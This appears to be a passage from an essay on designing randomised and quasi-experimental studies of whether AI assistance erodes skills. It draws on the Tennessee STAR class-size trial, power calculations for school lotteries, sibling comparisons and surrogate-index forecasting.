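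The comparison estimates the effect of a school offering AI assistance for five extra years, averaged over all its pupils, including those who don't use it. That effect includes any changes in how teachers teach. Once the late schools start, the comparison is between longer and shorter exposure, as happened to Chen and colleagues within a single semester. A gap of several years between the groups is therefore very useful, even if it is hard to defend politically.

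The biggest threat to the trial is that pupils in the late schools already use chatbots at home. Schools can't prevent that, so the lottery should assign something a chatbot at home doesn't provide. For example, the early schools could train teachers to have pupils attempt each problem before asking an AI. The trial would then show how skill depends on the way pupils grow up with AI, which is also the part a ministry can control.

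Pupils who change schools are another threat. Bloom, Richburg-Hayes and Black (2005) warn in *Using Covariates to Improve Precision* that dropping these pupils biases the comparison if the programme itself affects who moves. Following every pupil avoids this problem, and official records make it affordable.

### What the Tennessee class-size trial showed

Researchers have already followed pupils from a school experiment into adulthood. Between 1985 and 1989, Tennessee's Project STAR randomly assigned 11,571 children in 79 schools to small classes of about 15 or ordinary classes of about 22. The assignment lasted from kindergarten to third grade, roughly ages five to nine. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) later linked 95% of these children to American tax records. That share differed by less than 0.02 percentage points between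 small and ordinary classes, so the loss of participants that spoils many long trials was hardly a problem.

Children in small classes scored 4.8 percentile points higher at the end of their first year in the project. By eighth grade the gain was no longer statistically significant, but at age 20 the share in college was 1.8 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 26.4% (p = 0.06). *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Childhood Investments on Postsecondary Attainment* (Dynarski, Hyman and Schanzenbach, 2013) used college enrolment records up to about age 30 and found that enrolment was 2.7 points higher overall and 7.3 points higher in the poorest third of schools. An earlier follow-up, *The Effect of Attending a Small Class in the Early Grades* (Krueger and Whitmore, 2000), had found that children from small classes were more likely to take a college entrance exam.

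If AI's effects followed the same pattern, pupils might show no difference in an exam at fourteen and still differ at twenty. A trial of AI should therefore keep following pupils even if it finds no difference in the middle years.

STAR also shows how hard some adult outcomes are to measure. Chetty and colleagues estimated that people from small classes earned $124 a year less at ages 25 to 27, with a plausible range from about $780 less to $535 more. Based on the pupils' test scores, they would have expected a gain of $432, which is inside that range, so the trial couldn't distinguish a realistic gain from none. Dynarski and colleagues suggest that the small-class group was still studying at 27 and hadn't had time to earn more. College attendance and earnings also aren't direct measures of skill, so a trial of AI would need to give at least a sample of the pupils an unaided test as adults.

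Tennessee's organisers made some mistakes that a new trial could avoid. They didn't test the children before the experiment began, and their records of the original assignment are incomplete. About 12% of the pupils had an incomplete name or birth date on file, and Dynarski and colleagues couldn't tell pupils who never went to college from those whose college records failed to match. Their college database also covered only about 80% of undergraduates in Tennessee when these pupils left school. A country with national identity numbers would have few of these problems.

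### How many schools a trial needs

Bloom and colleagues give a formula for the smallest effect that a lottery among schools can reliably detect. With equal groups and at least 40 or so schools, it is roughly

$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\left[\rho\,(1-R_C^2) + \frac{(1-\rho)(1-R_I^2)}{m}\right]\times\frac{4}{J}}$$

Here $J$ is the number of schools, $m$ is the number of pupils tested in each, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. $R_C^2$ is the share of the variation between schools that earlier scores can predict, and $R_I^2$ is the same share for the variation within schools. The 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is that large.

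Suppose a ministry enrols 400 schools with 60 pupils each, and $\rho$ = 0.15, $R_C^2$ = 0.7 and $R_I^2$ = 0.5. The bracketed term is 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.5 / 60 = 0.052. Multiplying by 4/400 gives 0.00052, and the square root of that is 0.023. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.06 SD, which is about 6 PISA points, or a third of a school year. A loss of 0.01 SD a year would take six years to become detectable.

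| Design | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 400 schools, 60 pupils each | 0.064 SD |
| 400 schools, 120 pupils each | 0.062 SD |
| 800 schools, 60 pupils each | 0.045 SD |
| 400 schools, 60 pupils each, no earlier scores | 0.113 SD |
| 40 schools, 60 pupils each | 0.20 SD |

Testing more pupils in each school adds little precision, because pupils in the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods. Earlier scores add much more, and without them the ministry would need about 1,260 schools to match the precision of 400 schools with them. In data from five American city districts, Bloom and colleagues found that using earlier scores cut the number of schools needed to about a half in elementary schools, a fifth in middle schools and a tenth in high schools.

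They also found that a school's average score from earlier years worked as well as individual pupils' scores. But *Precision Gains from Publically Available School Proficiency Measures* found that a trial using only published school results would need nearly twice as many schools as one using pupils' own scores. Published results often give only the share of pupils who reached a certain level, which probably explains the difference.

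Earlier scores predict later scores less well as the time between them grows. Bloom and colleagues found only a modest decline over the first few years, but it may be larger over ten. If $R_C^2$ fell to 0.4 and $R_I^2$ to 0.25, the smallest detectable effect with 400 schools would rise to about 0.09 SD.

#### When the lottery barely changes use

The 0.064 SD is an average over all pupils in the schools, whether or not the lottery changed what they did. If the lottery changes AI use by only 20 percentage points, the trial could detect an effect on the pupils whose use changed only if it were at least 0.064 / 0.20 = 0.32 SD, which is more than a year and a half of schooling. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD on those pupils, the ministry would need about 4,100 schools, more than all the state secondary schools in England.

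Increasing the lottery's effect on AI use is much cheaper than adding schools. If the lottery changed use by 60 percentage points, a trial with the same 400 schools could detect an effect as small as 0.11 SD. A pilot should measure the change in use before anyone pays for the full trial.

Most current trials are far too small to detect a lasting effect. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in British classrooms, where human tutors supervised everything the AI tutor did. With 165 pupils split into two equal groups, and without earlier scores to adjust for, a trial can detect only effects of about 0.44 SD or larger. A trial that size can show whether a tutor is promising and safe to test further, which was the purpose of this one.

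### Encouraging or restricting use at random

Where people already choose their own tools, researchers can encourage or discourage AI use among randomly chosen people. They could give some families a free chatbot subscription and a lesson on using it as a tutor. They could also pay some teenagers to block chatbots during homework and use an app to record whether the block stays on. After a year or more, everyone would take the same unaided test.

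Dividing the difference in scores between the groups by the difference in use estimates the effect on people whose use changed because of the offer. Encouraging people to use AI mostly affects light users, because heavy users already have a chatbot. Paying people to stop can reach some heavy users, who are more relevant to the concern about deskilling over a generation. When Contractor and Reyes allowed AI in a supervised room, about 70% of students used it, compared with almost none when they banned it. The difference would probably be smaller in a year-long study at home.

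If researchers randomise 10,000 individual pupils and earlier scores predict half of the variation in outcomes, they can detect an average effect of about 0.04 SD. If AI use differs by 20 percentage points between the groups, that average corresponds to an effect of 0.20 SD on the pupils whose use changed. With a 60-point difference, it corresponds to 0.07 SD. Tripling the difference in use lowers the smallest detectable effect on these pupils as much as recruiting nine times as many pupils would.

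The calculation assumes that the offer affects skill only through AI use. This assumption could fail if a teenager paid $20 a month to do homework without AI also takes homework more seriously. Researchers can account for this by paying the control group the same amount to block something harmless, such as a shopping app. The lesson on using chatbots might also teach good study habits, so the control group should get a lesson of the same length on studying without AI.

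Teenagers can also evade a block by using a friend's phone. Usage records from their own devices won't show this, so researchers should ask them about it privately and randomise whole classes, which puts friends in the same class under the same rule.

### Removing AI at random times at work

Employers control their staff's tools, so they can take AI away and see what happens. Most studies that take AI away do it only once, right after the task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), adults worked on a task with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did modestly better, but only among less educated participants and mainly on an open-ended question. A single test a few minutes later can't show whether such a gain lasts.

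A stronger study would run for years. A hospital or software company could randomly assign half its staff to work one day a week without AI, while the other half use it every day. Every six months, each person would work without AI for ten days in a row, starting on a randomly chosen date. Assessors who don't know which group a person belongs to would score the work on days one, five and ten.

If staff who always have AI do worse on the first day without it but catch up by the tenth, they were probably just out of the habit. If the gap remains on the tenth day and grows from one year to the next, they are losing skill. The weekly day without AI also tests a possible remedy, which a company could keep if it worked.

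Choosing the dates of tests without AI at random prevents people from practising in advance and managers from picking quiet weeks. Cases should also go to staff at random during the test, or colleagues may keep difficult cases away from someone working without AI.

The ten days without AI give staff practice, which could restore some of the skill the test is meant to measure. Testing only a random third of the staff each time would let researchers check whether people who had taken earlier tests did better. Some staff will also use chatbots on their phones, and those who depend most on AI may leave a company that keeps taking it away.

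Medical trials would need many cases. Researchers would need about 2,650 unaided colonoscopies in each group to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 25%, and more if the rate varies a lot between doctors. The Polish study of colonoscopy clinics had 648 after AI was introduced. If working without AI puts patients at risk, doctors could review recorded procedures instead, though finding a polyp in a video is easier than steering the camera towards it.

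This design measures deskilling in adults. It can provide little evidence about people who never learned the skill unless it includes trainees and randomises when they get AI.

### Comparing siblings and neighbouring school years

If researchers cannot assign access to AI by lottery, they can compare siblings who first had it at different ages. Siblings share parents, a home and usually a school, so this removes many of the differences that bias comparisons of users with non-users. Bratsberg and Rogeberg used the same approach to study falling IQ scores in Norway.

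If AI arrives everywhere in the same year, a child's age at first exposure depends only on birth year. Siblings also differ in birth order and in the year they take each test, so researchers need towns or schools where AI arrived in different years.

If two brothers, born in 2010 and 2014, each take a reading test at fifteen and their town's schools adopt an AI tutor in 2026, the older brother takes the test before the tutor arrives and the younger one after three years with it. In another town, which adopts the tutor in 2030, brothers born in the same years both take the test before it arrives. If younger brothers score 12 points below older ones in the early town and 8 points below in the late town, the estimated effect of three years with the tutor is a loss of 4 points, or 0.04 SD.

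Comparing siblings in two towns gives the right estimate only if they would otherwise have followed the same pattern in both, which researchers can check with older pairs. Errors in the record of who used AI are especially damaging because siblings often use it similarly, so errors make up more of the recorded difference between them. The date a school adopted a tool is more reliable than a teenager's memory of using it. Older siblings may also teach younger ones to use a chatbot, or share an account with them.

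Comparisons between neighbouring school years are easier to find. Suppose a school gives pupils who enter in 2027 an AI tutor for five years, while those who entered in 2026 never get one. The two groups have mostly the same teachers and come from the same area, but only the 2027 group has had the tutor.

Researchers could also compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The oldest children in a school year usually do better than the youngest, so researchers would have to subtract the same gap from years before the tutor arrived. A weakness of all these comparisons is that teachers may change how they teach both groups.

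### Forecasting the long run from the short run

Waiting twenty years is too slow for most decisions. A surrogate is a result that arrives early and predicts a later outcome, as tumour size predicts survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one forecast, using two sets of data. A trial shows how the treatment changes the short-run results. A separate study that has followed other people for longer shows how those short-run results predict the long-run outcome. In the simplest version the forecast is

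$$\hat{\tau} = \gamma_1 \hat{\tau}_1 + \gamma_2 \hat{\tau}_2 + \dots$$

where $\hat{\tau}_1$ is the trial's effect on the first short-run result and $\gamma_1$ is how strongly that result predicts the long-run outcome when the others are held fixed.

In the Tennessee data, the effect of small classes on college attendance at 20 was close to the effect forecast from early test scores. Among these pupils, each extra percentile point on the early test went with a 0.36 percentage point higher chance of being in college at 20. Small classes raised scores by 4.8 percentile points, so the forecast is 4.8 × 0.36 = 1.7 percentage points, and the measured effect was 1.8. The forecast was less accurate for attending college at any time before 27. It was 2.4 points, while the measured effect was 1.6, though that estimate is uncertain.

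Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job programme that had followed people for nine years. They combined results from the first six quarters with data from three other places to forecast the nine-year effect in Riverside. The forecast was close to the measured effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

#### The surrogacy assumption

The method depends on surrogacy, which means that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run results. In symbols, once researchers know the surrogates $S$ and a person's earlier characteristics $X$, knowing whether the person got the treatment $W$ says nothing more about the long-run outcome $Y$:

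$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Researchers can't check the surrogacy assumption in the basic setup, because nobody in the trial has a long-run outcome yet. Dynarski and colleagues could check it for class size, because they had both early test scores and college attendance. When they added the scores from kindergarten to third grade to their model, the effect of small classes on college attendance fell to zero, as the assumption predicts.

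Later test scores would have been a much worse guide to the long-term effect of small classes. By eighth grade the effect on scores had faded, and Chetty and colleagues found that early scores did not help predict earnings once eighth-grade scores were taken into account. An earnings forecast that used both would therefore have predicted almost no benefit, yet small classes raised college attendance.

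Forecasting adult literacy from a trial's effect on reading at fifteen requires assuming that AI affects adult literacy only through reading at fifteen, which is doubtful. Suppose a trial lowers unaided reading at fifteen by 0.10 SD, and in older data each SD of reading at fifteen predicts 0.6 SD of adult literacy. The forecast is then a loss of 0.06 SD in adults. But people who relied on AI at school may go on relying on it at work and get less practice for another fifteen years. The forecast would leave out that further loss, because it happens after the test at fifteen. It would also leave out later gains, for instance if pupils who learned to use AI as a tutor kept learning from it as adults.

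Athey and colleagues' method also requires comparability: the surrogates must predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. The adults whose records link school tests to later literacy grew up without chatbots. A good reading score in 2000 probably meant that someone read a lot and would keep reading, which may not be true of a good score in 2030.

Another problem is that hidden influences, such as family, affect both test scores at fifteen and literacy at thirty, so the link between the two can look stronger than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that forecasts will then overstate the long-run effect. It also describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the short-run result but worsens the long-run one. Homework done with AI could plausibly have this effect. *The Proximal Surrogate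 Index* (2026) adapts the method to data with hidden influences, but it needs assumptions of its own.

Technology companies face the same difficulty when they test changes to their products. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of these tests, calls the simplest approach an "autosurrogate". It uses the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect. Extrapolating from a 15-minute chatbot experiment to a career is similar, but usually omits the conversion factor.

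Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-run effects in several past trials. No such library exists for AI, because no trial has run long enough. The best use of the method is probably to forecast long-run effects from each year's results in a school lottery, publish the forecasts, and later compare them with the actual effects.

### Spillovers and changing AI models

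Pupils who have an AI tutor may help friends who don't, and their teachers may change homework for everyone. Bloom and colleagues recommend randomising whole schools where classrooms would influence each other. To measure that influence, researchers can randomise twice, first drawing lots for which districts offer the tutor to 80% of pupils and which to 20%, then drawing lots for the individual pupils. Pupils without the tutor in the two kinds of district differ only in how many people around them have it, so any difference in their scores is spillover.

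Using 60 districts instead of 400 schools reduces precision. If districts vary about as much as schools do, the smallest detectable effect rises to about 0.16 SD. National changes, such as a new exam syllabus or a shift in teenagers' views about which skills will be worth having, would still affect every district.

A ten-year trial can't keep the AI the same, because pupils in schools kept on the 2027 version would use something better on their phones. It makes more sense to assign schools whatever AI tutor the ministry currently supplies and record its version and features each month. The trial then estimates the effect of that policy, averaged over many models.

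Because new pupils enter the schools every year, researchers can check whether old results still apply. If pupils who start in 2027 and pupils who start in 2030, with far better models, both lose 0.05 SD after two years, the early result probably doesn't depend much on the model. If the effects differ, the older findings are out of date.

### The ethics of withholding AI

Some parents will object if a lottery denies their child an AI tutor, and others will object if it imposes one. As long as nobody knows whether the tool helps or harms unaided skill over several years, neither group of children is clearly worse off. A lottery is also a fair way to share the tool when the ministry can't supply everyone at once. Withholding it purely for research is harder to defend when the money and staff are available.

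The lottery should never stop pupils from using AI on their own, and teenagers who agree to limit their AI use for pay should be able to leave whenever they like. Disabled pupils who need AI to read or write should have it in every group.

Before the trial starts, the organisers should agree on the result that would make them stop. For example, a loss of 0.2 SD after two years might oblige them to withdraw the tutor or change it. The trial then couldn't show what ten years of use would have done, but that is acceptable because no ministry could justify continuing after such a loss.

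Linking school records to later tax or health records also needs safeguards, because children can't consent to being followed into their thirties. Chetty and colleagues used tax data after the authorities had removed individual identifiers. A new trial could do the same and contact participants again when they turn eighteen.

### Deciding in advance what would count as a loss

Researchers who measure ten skills in five groups of pupils will probably find a statistically significant result by chance. Before the study, they should publish which skill, age and test are their main focus, and which groups they will examine separately. The finding that only less educated adults gained from AI, for instance, is more convincing if the researchers had planned to look for it.

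Economists often file trial plans in the public AEA RCT Registry. One entry, for a 380-school trial of training for school leaders, gives in advance the smallest effect on pupils that the trial can detect, 0.19 standard deviations (SD). Readers will therefore know that a null result doesn't rule out an effect of 0.1 SD.

A plan for an AI trial should also set a margin, the largest change that everyone agrees to ignore. With a margin of 0.1 SD and 400 schools, the 95% range around the result will extend about 0.045 SD each way. The researchers could commit themselves to these verdicts:

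| 95% range of the estimated effect | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −0.22 to −0.13 SD | Meaningful loss |
| −0.12 to −0.03 SD | Some loss, possibly too small to matter |
| −0.05 to +0.04 SD | No meaningful change |
| +0.11 to +0.20 SD | Meaningful gain |

The trial would have an 80% chance of reaching the first verdict if the true loss were about 0.16 SD. With a margin of 0.05 SD, it could almost never conclude that nothing important had changed, because the range would fit inside the margin only if the estimate was within about 0.005 SD of zero. A ministry that cares about small losses should therefore plan for more schools before the draw.

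The margin should also depend on the length of exposure. Gentzkow and Shapiro's television study is a good model because it ruled out losses larger than about 0.03 SD for each preschool year of exposure, which is much more useful than reporting only that an effect "was not significant."

### The case against running such a study

Sceptics can object that a lottery measures the wrong thing, because nearly every teenager already has a chatbot and the lottery changes only what the school adds. If the main harm is that teachers everywhere set less writing, or that pupils stop believing a skill is worth learning, it will reach both groups and the trial will show no effect. Politicians may then announce that AI is harmless. The final results would also arrive around 2045, when today's tools will be obsolete.

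A trial can't measure the total effect of AI on a generation. Trends in test scores include that effect, but they also reflect everything else that changed. A trial can, however, test whether one way of using AI at school leaves pupils more skilled than another. That result is more useful to an education ministry, which can change how schools use AI but can't remove chatbots from society.

The delay is a weaker objection. Supervised exams would give results every year, and Tennessee's early scores predicted college attendance well. Ministries will buy these tools and hand them out in some order anyway, so choosing the order by lottery adds little to the cost. People could misread a null result, and the best protection is to report how much the lottery changed use beside it. If it changed use by only 5 points, the researchers should say that the trial failed to test the question.

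Sceptics also doubt that a government will keep the late schools waiting for five years, and this objection is harder to answer. Ministers change, parents complain, and a promising first-year result makes delay look cruel. Even a two-year gap would be useful, since two school years of randomly assigned exposure is much longer than any AI trial so far. But researchers would still have to forecast the effect of a whole childhood of exposure, and those forecasts would rest on assumptions.
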